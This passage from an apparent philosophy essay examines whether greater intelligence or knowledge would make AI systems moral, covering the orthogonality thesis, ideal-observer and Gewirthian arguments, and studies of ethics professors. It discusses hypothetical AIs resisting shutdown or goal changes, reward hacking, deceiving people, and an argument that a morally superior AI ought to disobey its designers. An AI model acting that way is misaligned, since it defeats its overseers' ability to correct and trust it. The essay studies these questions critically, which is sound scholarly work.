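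Many internalists hold only the weaker view that a sincere moral judgement moves people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine need not be psychologically normal. It might not be practically rational in the required sense either, for the same reason that the man who ignores Tuesdays might not be.

### Could a machine see that its goal was worthless?

People sometimes give up a goal because they come to think it is pointless or wrong. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think a truly intelligent machine could do the same. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that warnings about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, meaning the kind people have and more of it. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of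 reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon think general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Those who warn about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find no principled way to separate what it could realise from what it couldn't.

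A machine able to understand banks and bribery could also understand the victims of a robbery, and neither Häggström nor Dung denies this. Häggström replies that being able to consider an idea is different from accepting it. If "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", the machine will correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad, as long as it wins as many games either way. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine will agree that killing everyone is bad and go ahead anyway, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

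Dung distinguishes the ability to revise a goal from a motive to revise it. The parcel machine has the same reason not to change its own goal as it had to stop its operators from changing it. It would judge a new goal, such as the welfare of the town, only by how many parcels would be delivered on time. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. Dung, in a short summary of his paper, compares it to playing for a football team. If you want your team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who supports the opposition.

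*Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, points out that people can understand the process that made them without adopting its "aim". People who study evolutionary biology learn that natural selection favoured whatever spread their ancestors' genes, but this doesn't lead them to spend their lives donating to sperm and egg banks.

A machine might still change its final goal under unusual conditions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker gives up its goal at once, because doing so produces the most paperclips.

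The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which Lindenfors was questioning.

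Human beings are the obvious reason to question it. Dung gives two replies. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. The second is that machines may get their goals in a different way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, and engineers can reward almost anything. One system trained on a video game went round in circles indefinitely because doing so earned rewards. Getting better at collecting rewards would not have given it the goal of playing the game properly.

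Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs using whatever reward they chose, and he says his reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Pretraining is one such way, and it is unclear whether a language model has any final goals at that stage. His evidence is therefore weakest for the systems that come closest to being good or bad by default.

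The human examples also support Müller and Cannon's argument less than they seem to. People have many aims at once and can use one to criticise another. Before the game began, the adult who lets the child win at chess already wanted the child to be happy. A machine with many competing aims might also revise some of them, and a machine trained on human writing may well have such aims. But its stronger aims would determine where its reflection led, so reflection alone would not make it kind if kindness was not already among them.

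Häggström mentions an intermediate possibility, which Armstrong suggested to him. Machines that reflect on their goals might settle on one of several stable sets of values, rather than keeping their original values or all reaching the same ones. Designers would then not need to get a machine's values exactly right, but they would have to start it close enough to a good set for reflection to lead it there.

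### Do knowledge and morality grow together?

A defender of the machine can accept that an agent might in principle be brilliant and indifferent to others, but argue that becoming brilliant normally teaches an agent to be good. In his summary, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and names Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception.

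This is poor evidence. Einstein and many of the other physicists who left Germany were Jewish, and the government began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, so they hardly needed exceptional insight to see what was wrong with it. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more careful argument, based on how children learn, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He suggests that learning to understand the world and becoming responsive to moral considerations may have a common root. A baby has to predict the people around her, so she learns to model what they want and believe, at first by comparing them with herself and later as separate people. She needs the same models to notice that somebody is in trouble. By the second year, toddlers will spontaneously help a stranger finish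 a task without being promised a reward. At three or four, children from a range of cultures will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair.

Railton thinks trust and cooperation are part of how people become intelligent. A baby who refused to rely on anyone without proof that they were reliable would never get the experience that could provide it. Language works only because most speakers are usually sincere and helpful. Manipulative people can do well by exploiting such a community, but he knows of no human community where most people are manipulative. Similarly, he says a fleet of self-driving cars that share what they learn will learn to drive far sooner than one in which each car keeps its data to itself to gain an advantage. Concern for others might therefore be so much a part of general intelligence that engineers could not easily remove it without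 damaging the rest.

Dung replies that Railton's evidence is about moral abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A machine could become extremely good at recognising what people need and not care whether they get it. This is a fair answer to Railton's evidence about modelling other minds. Railton says that a machine could do the work of empathy without feelings as long as it gave "intrinsic weight" to other people's goals, and modelling those goals, however accurately, gives them no weight.

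But it does not fully answer the part about cooperation. Toddlers who help strangers show motivation as well as understanding, and if a learner had to start out that way, goals and intelligence would be linked in practice. A machine may not need to. People trusted, taught and shared with one another over thousands of years, and a language model can learn the results from their writing without having cooperated with anyone. A group of machines could also cooperate with one another, like the cars, and still treat people as obstacles. Railton reports a mild version of this in children, who come to favour members of their own group as they learn more about social relations.

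*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the August 2026 paper that expects language models to be ethical by default, makes a stronger claim than Railton. It argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values from the same sentences. Few writers continue "Killing innocent people is" with "OK", so a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will not either. If asked to design a better paperclip factory, it will not suggest using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training text would make that a plausible next step.

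The paper adds that an agent with intelligence but no values of this kind could not function. Endlessly many things might interfere with a paperclip factory, from rust and termites to sunspots. An agent with a single goal would have to work out how each one affected the supply of paperclips, and no computer could finish. This is a version of the frame problem in AI research, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant. According to the paper, people solve it with many overlapping values that direct their attention to what matters, and language models learn this solution from human writing.

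The observation about training text is important because it gives a reason to expect some link between knowledge and values in the machines people actually build. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which allows for such a link. The argument about relevance is weaker, because judging what is relevant requires values of some kind, but not necessarily moral ones. A burglar can tell that an open window matters and the colour of the curtains does not because he wants something from the house.

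Human writing also contains more than one set of values. After the words "The general assured his men that killing innocent people was", a plausible next word might not be "wrong". A model trained to continue text plausibly must be able to write both the general's speech and the objections to it. If the model acted at all, which of these it acted on would depend on what it had learned from the human record as a whole.

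### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways greater intelligence might make a machine treat people well. It argues that each is either insufficient or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately prepare for it.

The machine might be kind out of self-interest. A trader who expects to deal with the same customers for years has a good reason to be honest, and a more intelligent trader will see that reason more clearly. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Lincoln Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Fox explained that self-interest may not be enough, because this sort of kindness depends on other people's ability to watch, reward and punish, and we may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. Fox gave the example of horses. Owners had a good reason to feed their horses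 while they needed them to pull ploughs and carts, but in the United States the number of horses fell steeply once tractors and lorries could do the work. Like the parcel machine, a superintelligence would have less reason to cooperate as it became more capable.

A machine might instead acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, which would remain even when kindness no longer benefited it. Bostrom describes how an agent that needs partners may find that nobody will deal with it unless they can trust it, so it makes keeping its commitments one of its final goals and lets them check that it has done so. People could benefit greatly from this, provided that they could read the machine's goals well enough to tell a real change from a pretence. The machine would also need a reason to make the change while it still depended on them. Even then, it would need to change only as much as the deal required,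 so it might keep its word to its partners for ever and have no concern for anyone who had nothing to offer.

The remaining route is for the machine to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox argued in his talk that neither simple nor complicated goals would reliably lead to this. A machine with a simple goal might use up the things people need, and most complicated goals would require arranging the world's atoms in ways that people could not survive. This last point is less worrying than it sounds, because developers don't choose goals at random. Müller and Cannon also point out that Fox and Shulman model intelligence on AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises a reward it cannot revise. We can't infer from such a model whether a real machine would reconsider its goals.

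Lincoln Cannon agrees with Fox that designers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to appear, but he doubts that this is the only way it could arise. He points out that people and existing programs have competing goals and adjust between them, and that the animal rights movement is gaining influence although animals can't reward anyone for it. The movement is good evidence that kindness can persist after it stops being useful, but weaker evidence that intelligence produced the kindness. The first people to campaign against beating cart horses knew no facts about horses that the carters didn't, but they minded seeing them beaten.

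## Would a fully informed agent arrive at one correct morality?

The carters and the people who campaigned against them disagreed about whether the horses' pain mattered. A machine that knew every fact about horses would still have to decide whether their pain mattered, even if it were certain to act on its conclusion. Some philosophers think complete knowledge and careful reasoning would lead any agent to the same correct morality. Others think two agents could know everything, reason perfectly and still disagree about what is right.

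### From facts to values

In the *Treatise*, Hume complains that writers on morality spend pages describing what is the case and then suddenly switch to what people ought to do, without explaining how the second follows from the first. His point is about logic. Take this short argument:

1. Whipping this horse causes it pain.
2. Therefore nobody ought to whip this horse.

The fact that a carter is hurting his horse doesn't imply that he ought to stop. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that nobody ought to cause pain without a good reason. A carter who rejects this premise can accept that he is hurting the horse and deny that he ought to stop, without contradicting himself. Telling him more about the horse's nerves would only give him more detail about the pain.

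A machine with complete knowledge would know that most people accept the missing premise. This is another fact about what people believe, and it doesn't show that they are right, just as most free Romans' acceptance of slavery didn't show that slavery was right.

The philosopher John Searle tried to derive an obligation from facts in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). He argued that if Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", then Jones has made a promise, so he has an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics replied that this works only for people who already accept the rules of promising. An anthropologist can report that under a clan's rules a man ought to avenge his brother, without agreeing that he should. A machine could likewise describe every moral code in history without accepting any of them.

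Hume's point leaves open whether there are moral truths, since the missing premise may itself be true. Some realists also think that moral facts are natural facts under another description, much as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Chemists had to discover that fact because nobody could have deduced it from the word "water". A machine might discover what goodness is in a similar way, but it would need a method for telling which acts were good, because the historical record doesn't come with them marked.

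### The ideal observer

One method is to ask how a perfect judge would react. Adam Smith and Hume both used versions of this idea, and the American philosopher Roderick Firth developed it in detail in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his theory, calling an act right means roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. A machine with complete knowledge of human history closely resembles this observer but lacks some of its traits.

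| Firth's trait | What it means | Does the imagined machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience about non-moral facts | Knows everything except what is right and wrong | Yes, if its knowledge extends beyond history |
| Omnipercipience | Can vividly imagine everything it knows, including other people's experiences | Doubtful, if it has never felt anything |
| Disinterestedness | Has no interests tied to particular people or things | Somebody would have to show this |
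| Dispassionateness | Has no jealousy, personal hatred or similar feelings about particular individuals | Yes |
| Consistency | Reacts in the same way to the same kind of case | Plausibly |
| Normality in other respects | Otherwise resembles an ordinary human being | No |

Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular, as an encyclopedia-style entry on the site of EPFL, a Swiss university, explains. We would be defining what is right by the reactions of someone who already knew what was right. The observer therefore has to reach a verdict by reacting to the nonmoral facts.

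The requirement that Firth's observer be an otherwise normal person is therefore more important than it looks. The observer is dispassionate, with no favourites or enemies, but it can still be appalled by a massacre. A machine without feelings could know every detail of the massacre and have no reaction, so we could learn nothing about right and wrong from its response.

Impartiality also needs separate evidence, because an agent with no passions can still be biased. The parcel machine has no passions, yet it would settle every dispute about a road in favour of its lorries. It treats people equally in a sense, because none of them matter to it, but moral impartiality requires that everyone matters, and matters equally.

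Another American philosopher, Richard Brandt, objected in the 1950s that two observers could have all of Firth's traits and still react differently, perhaps because they grew up in different societies. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as an account of how people can genuinely disagree about ethics, since it gives everyone the same standard. That is an advantage over theories on which each person only reports his own feelings. But the standard gives an answer only if all ideal observers would react alike, and nobody has shown that they would.

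### What we would want if we knew everything

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt starts from people's own desires and asks which would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, meaning repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Someone who dreads dogs because one bit him as a boy might lose the fear after thinking often enough about how few dogs bite. Brandt calls the desires that survive rational, and he defines a good thing as one that a person would rationally want.

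Railton proposed a similar account in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him whether he wants them or not.

On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie himself would want if he knew everything. A machine with complete knowledge could give him excellent advice, but its own wants would at most determine what is good for the machine. Railton extends the account to morality by adding that the right policy is roughly the one people would have reason to approve if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. He includes this equal weighting in the definition and doesn't claim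 that information alone would produce it.

Railton also argues that when a society ignores a group's interests, the group's members tend to become discontented and resist, which pushes the society towards taking those interests into account. If so, a full record of strikes and revolts would be evidence about whose interests the powerful had neglected, and a machine could read that record far better than we can. It would learn less about those who cannot revolt, such as infants and animals, and about people whose masters had learned how to prevent revolts.

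Critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one mind can't take in every possible life and compare them fairly. An Amish farmer's experience of life depends partly on never having known any other, so a touring musician couldn't find out what it is like by taking over the farm. Someone might live each life with no memory of the others and get all the memories back at the end, but the shock could leave them unable to judge.

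Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Appreciating a certain life takes a certain character, and one person may not be able to have both a gambler's nerve and a nun's patience. If a woman were changed so that she could appreciate both lives, she might have so little in common with her old self that her old self would have no special reason to take her advice.

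A machine might avoid some of this difficulty. If it could have experiences, it could run a separate copy of itself through each life and collect the reports. But the copy that had lived as a nun would presumably rank the lives differently from the copy that had lived as a gambler. The machine would need a way to weigh these rankings, and living another life wouldn't provide one.

### Does consistency commit an agent to other people's rights?

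The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought morality could do without both ideal reactions and informed desires. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tried to show that anyone who acts at all must respect other people's rights or contradict himself. In outline, he argues that:

1. Someone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. She can't achieve her purposes without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods.
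3. She must therefore hold that she has a right to them, and that other people ought not to take them away.
4. Her reason for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent can give the same reason, so to be consistent she must accept that they have the right too.

Gewirth calls the right in the third step prudential because it rests only on the agent's own needs. It becomes moral in the fifth step, when she must also uphold other people's interests. If the argument worked, it would also apply to the parcel machine, which needs to keep running in order to deliver anything. The machine would contradict itself if it harmed its operators.

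Per Bauhn, who defends Gewirth, acknowledges in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) that most of the criticism has been aimed at the move from an agent's own needs to other people's rights. A goalkeeper needs the ball to stay out of her net and does everything she can to stop it, but she doesn't have to think that the striker ought not to shoot. Consistency requires her to admit that the goalkeeper at the other end has just as good a reason to make saves, but it doesn't require her to help him. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The parcel machine could likewise accept that its operators have every reason to protect themselves, and conclude that it had better act first.

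Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), also objected to the third step. He argued that needing something is different from having a right to it, and said that no ancient language had an expression for "a right" in the modern sense. If he is correct, the historical record contains centuries of people who pursued their purposes without claiming the rights Gewirth says every agent must claim.

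Bauhn is more concerned with another gap, which has received less attention. A prudent agent might claim only what she needs for her particular purposes, not the freedom and well-being that agents need in general. He replies that prudence requires her to identify with the role of an agent as such. That seems reasonable for a person, who may want quite different things in ten years. It is less convincing for a machine with a single fixed goal, which could claim only what that goal requires.

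Beyleveld has defended Gewirth's conclusion, but in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011) he concedes that it has met "widespread scepticism". There he uses only the first part of Gewirth's argument and adds the premise that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. He argues that anyone who accepts both must interpret human rights in Gewirth's way. This version is easier to defend, but a machine that didn't already believe in human equality could ignore it.

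### The man who knows everything and likes suffering

Christine Korsgaard, like Gewirth, thinks that acting for reasons commits us to morality. She argues that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. The best-known counterexample comes from Allan Gibbard, who discussed her lectures in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). He imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who knows all the facts and never makes a mistake in reasoning, but whose highest aim is to make other people suffer.

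Suppose we try to talk a fully informed tyrant out of torturing a prisoner. We tell him how much it will hurt, but he already knows, and chose the method for that reason. We ask how he would like it, and he says he would hate it and would have good reason to flee anyone who wanted to torture him. We offer him the testimony of everyone who has survived torture, but he has read it all. We warn him that tyrants tend to be murdered, but he has arranged for guards to protect him. Finally, we look for a conflict between his aims, such as a friend he wouldn't want to hurt or a wish for people to admire him, and find none. We have no more facts or logical objections to offer, and he still wants to torture the prisoner.

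Sharon Street accepts that such a man would have reason to torture. *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) defends her Humean constructivism, the view that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the values he already has. Elsewhere she softens the conclusion. She argues that no actual human is likely to meet the conditions, so we shouldn't picture an ordinary sadist. A mind that did meet them would be so unlike a human one that its reasons may shock us less the better we imagine it. She adds that the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

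Coherent eccentrics are harder to imagine than they first seem. Street has also defended Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, discusses a version in which he starts to care once Tuesday arrives and regrets the operation he has booked. His preferences on Monday and Tuesday would then conflict, so he would hardly be coherent.

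The real Caligula cared about more than cruelty. According to Roman historians, who were hostile to him, he adored his sister and craved applause, and his own guards killed him before he was thirty. His other values counted against his cruelty, so more knowledge and clearer thinking might have improved him. This supports a modest version of the hope that knowledge makes people better.

Street can say that coherent Caligulas are wildly unlikely because human beings come with attachments to other human beings, but this gives little reassurance about machines, since engineers could build a mind without such attachments. The machine would be unlikely to aim at suffering, since nobody has much reason to give it that goal, but a goal that ignored suffering would raise the same problem.

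A realist will say that Caligula is mistaken. The prisoner's agony is a reason not to torture him, and Caligula has failed to see it, so he doesn't know everything. Calling him fully informed assumes that there was no such fact to miss. An opponent can ask how he could have discovered it, since his other beliefs are fully coherent. The realist may answer that some people can't be argued out of rejecting a basic rule of logic, and they are still wrong.

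This reply seems fair, and I doubt that the example alone can settle the dispute.

It also concedes that Caligula could have every document ever written, know every event that has happened, and still not know the moral fact.

### If there are moral truths

Under moral realism, then, a machine with complete knowledge of history would still have to discover the moral facts, but it might be good at doing so. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that advanced AI systems might learn moral facts by reasoning. He mentions the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that pain and pleasure reveal what is bad and good, so any AI able to examine its own pain and pleasure would discover the moral truth automatically. That could work only if the machine had feelings. Caligula is a problem for this view too, because he can correctly conclude that his own pain is bad for him without concluding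 that other people's pain is bad.

Peter Singer, in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), sees some reason to believe that superintelligent beings would do as much good as possible without any special effort on our part, because beings that reason well are better able to be impartial. He follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought we could recognize through reason that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's. But Sidgwick also thought it rational for a person to put his own good first, and he never found an argument that settled whether impartiality or self-interest should take priority.

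If a machine did discover the moral truth, we might not like what it found. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to mathematical ones, which humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover. She argues that if an AI were a genuine moral agent and found that its designers' list of values contradicted the objective ones, it would have a duty to disobey them. In her main example, a machine that discovered it was a moral agent would reject any list that treated it as a mere tool.

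She sometimes writes as if such an AI would certainly follow the objective values, although she also says that moral agents are free to break moral rules. Her point about disobedience doesn't depend on that certainty. If a planter in Saint-Domingue in 1780 had asked a morally superior machine how to run his estate, and it had told him to free everyone enslaved there, he would probably have concluded that the machine was broken.

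We can't be sure that we aren't in the planter's position, perhaps in how we treat farm animals. But a machine with bad values might also give us shocking advice, just as confidently. Mathematicians who doubt a machine's theorem can check the proof line by line. Ethics has no such accepted procedure, so we would have to judge the machine's arguments using the same moral views we would give up if we accepted them.

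Realism doesn't guarantee a complete set of answers either. Parfit (2017), a realist, held that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise, a view he thought he took further than most other philosophers. If a town can afford a hospice or a music school but not both, there may be no fact about which is better. In that case, a machine that knew everything could only report that there is no such fact, and the town would still have to choose.

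### If there are none

If there are no moral truths of this kind, "morally superior" has meaning only relative to a standard, which somebody has to supply. Similarly, a dog-show judge who knew everything about dogs couldn't pick a winner until the kennel club told him what a good spaniel should look like.

If moral realism is false, what follows for the machine depends on which alternative is right. Error theorists think moral claims are assertions about moral facts, and that all of them are false because there are no such facts. On their view, it is false that either the machine or humanity is morally better than the other. Relativists think moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a culture or a person. A machine that always refused to fight might then be superior by Quaker standards and contemptible by Spartan ones. For a constructivist like Street, an agent's reasons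 depend on its own values, so the machine's reasons could differ from ours.

Even if there is no one correct morality, people who share a standard can use it to judge that one agent behaves better than another, and almost everyone's standards condemn Caligula. A machine that was honest, gentle and fair could be superior to us by standards most of us accept, but it would need to have acquired values that fit those standards.

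The machine couldn't consistently adopt every value in the human record, because those values conflict. It could resolve the conflict between revenge and mercy by giving up either one. Either resulting set of values might be coherent, and the machine couldn't determine from the record alone which to choose.

### When well-informed people disagree

Sekatskaya points out that there is currently no list of values that all experts would accept. They disagree about euthanasia, the sale of organs, and whether it is right to lie for a greater good. They also disagree about the theories behind these judgments. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung used, roughly a third of respondents favoured each of the three main approaches, which start from duties, consequences and character.

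Lu argues that a moral disagreement between humans and AI wouldn't refute universal moral truth, because either side might be mistaken. The same goes for disagreements among philosophers. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Parents who disagree about smacking often disagree about what it does to children, and a machine that knew the answer could bring them closer together. But the more facts two people share and the longer they have thought about a question, the harder it is to explain their disagreement by ignorance. A realist, who believes in universal moral truth, then has to say that this truth is hard to recognize even for informed, thoughtful people, which is also a reason to doubt that a machine would recognize it by default.

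Anti-realists have a simpler explanation, which is that people start from different values. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), Brandt described a possible case among the Hopi people of Arizona. Children caught small birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or receive some reward after death. He couldn't find one, and concluded that he and the Hopi had different attitudes to the birds' suffering. One outsider may easily have missed something, and many people who would condemn the children fish for fun. But if Brandt was right, telling both sides more about birds would not have ended the disagreement.

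Lu suggests that humans and AI might still agree on some moral judgements, because both could test their views against reasons and counterexamples. Researchers could look for this kind of agreement by giving several machines the same knowledge but different starting values and seeing whether they reach the same morality. If they did, realists would have some evidence, although a constructivist could reply that the starting values had not been different enough. Agreement between language models trained on the same human writing would be much weaker evidence, because they might have picked up the same opinions from it.

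## Do people who know more behave better?

Knowledge might tend to make agents better even if no amount of it guarantees that they will be good. Researchers can look for this tendency in humans by comparing people who know more with people who know less.

### Aaronson's challenge

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* while working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he argues that people who know more do tend to behave better. He accepts that a superintelligence could in principle care only about paperclips, but he rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can easily vary independently in the minds anyone is likely to meet or build.

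Aaronson says that people who accept the practical version can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. They would have to think that knowledge is good for those who share their values and that everyone else is better left ignorant. Aaronson believes that education does improve people, so he rejects the practical version. He instead holds what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that intelligence and goals can point in quite different directions without being fully independent. Some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He says a paperclip machine could master moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never use it to question its own goal, but that this wouldn't be trivial.

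He argues from history that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with widening people's sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. But he grants that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons.

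Aaronson partly concedes the obvious reply when he says knowledge is good for anyone whose values are close enough to one's own. Most people's values are close enough. If a man learns that a tight collar is hurting his dog, he loosens it because he never wanted to hurt the dog. Education could improve nearly everyone in this way but do nothing for a machine whose goals don't include avoiding harm to dogs. So we can consistently value education for people while expecting it to do little to improve machines' behavior.

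His claim that education changes people's goals would be a better answer, but it is hard to establish. Someone who comes to oppose slavery after reading a former slave's memoir may have acquired a new concern, or may have learned that an old one applied to more people than he had thought. Education also spread at the same time as wealth, newspapers and the vote, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Slaveholders were also often among the best-educated people in their societies.

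Aaronson has since become less confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a draft of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he says he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. In a comment under the post, he remains sceptical of strong forms of the thesis that they are independent, and compares it to the belief that having a PhD doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He calls it a huge question without an obvious answer.

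### Ethics professors

If moral knowledge improves conduct, professors who specialise in ethics should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* by surveying professors in five American states. They received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, 58% of those they had approached. The professors rated various acts from very morally bad to very morally good, then reported what they did themselves. The researchers also checked some of the behaviour directly, for instance by sending professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

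| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Call it bad not to have an organ donor mark on one's driving licence | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Have the mark | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Think a typical professor need not give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
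| Typical share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Average replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists held stricter views than other professors about meat, organ donation and charity, but did not clearly act on them. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score, ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and professors outside philosophy 4.5.

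Much of this evidence is what professors said about themselves, and the email results suggest it may be unreliable. Among 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three, only 31% answered all three. (Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.) But ethicists exaggerated about as much as other professors, so exaggeration probably doesn't hide a real difference between the groups.

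The two researchers also looked for better behaviour elsewhere and found little. Ethicists voted about as often as other professors and were no more courteous at conferences, although environmental ethicists left less rubbish in their meeting rooms. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* reports that ethics books were missing from 32 leading academic libraries more often than other philosophy books, though students also borrow ethics books. A repeat of the survey in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that ethicists there were more likely than other professors to be vegetarians.

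Schwitzgebel and Rust had set out several possibilities in advance. Reflection might lead people to moral truths and improve their conduct, change nothing, or help them invent excuses for what they were going to do anyway. People might also discover what is right and carry on as before, which Schwitzgebel and Rust call "motivationally ineffectual discovery". The figures for meat and organ donation fit this last possibility rather well, if the ethicists' views on both are right. Critics fear something similar from a machine that knows everything about ethics.

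Still, everyone in the survey was a professor, so the comparison can show whether studying ethics improves behavior more than a long education in another subject does, but not whether professors behave better than people who left school at fourteen. Ethicists may also have differed from their colleagues before they studied ethics. If people who find it hard to be good are drawn to the subject, studying it could have improved them a great deal and still left them only average.

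### A class about meat

An experiment can deal with that problem by teaching some people and not others. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the students in four large philosophy courses at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could also watch a video with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on what students ate, while Cokelet and Singer expected them to buy less meat.

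The researchers obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of larger purchases (those of at least $4.99) contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the share fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In the meat group, 43% agreed that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of the charity group. The drop in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks, and it came from many students buying a little less meat, since hardly anyone had become a vegetarian.

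This result calls for caution. Assignment to the groups was only partly random. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used it chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. The class made no visible difference to those choices, although only a third of students used their vouchers. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, so students may have been copying someone they liked.

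Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with assistants who had a variety of diets. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases among 113 students who took the class, and stayed level among 226 who did not. The comparison students were not enrolled in the courses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. This time half the classes watched a factory-farm film, which made no difference to students' opinions but may have affected their purchases.

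The effect might not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students how meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' meals, then gradually returned to roughly its original share by the end of the academic year.

It is also unclear why the class led students to buy less meat. Students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13), so changed opinions can't be the whole explanation. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that facts and arguments may have persuaded some students, that others may have felt disgust or guilt, and that knowing people who avoided meat may have made avoiding it seem more normal. A machine without feelings or friends could learn only from the facts and arguments, and nobody knows how much of the drop in purchases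 they caused.

Moral arguments can also backfire. Students in the charity group read an essay by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when that money could save a life. Afterwards, they were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge, or only then realised how much they would have to give up.

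### How a class could work when a career does not

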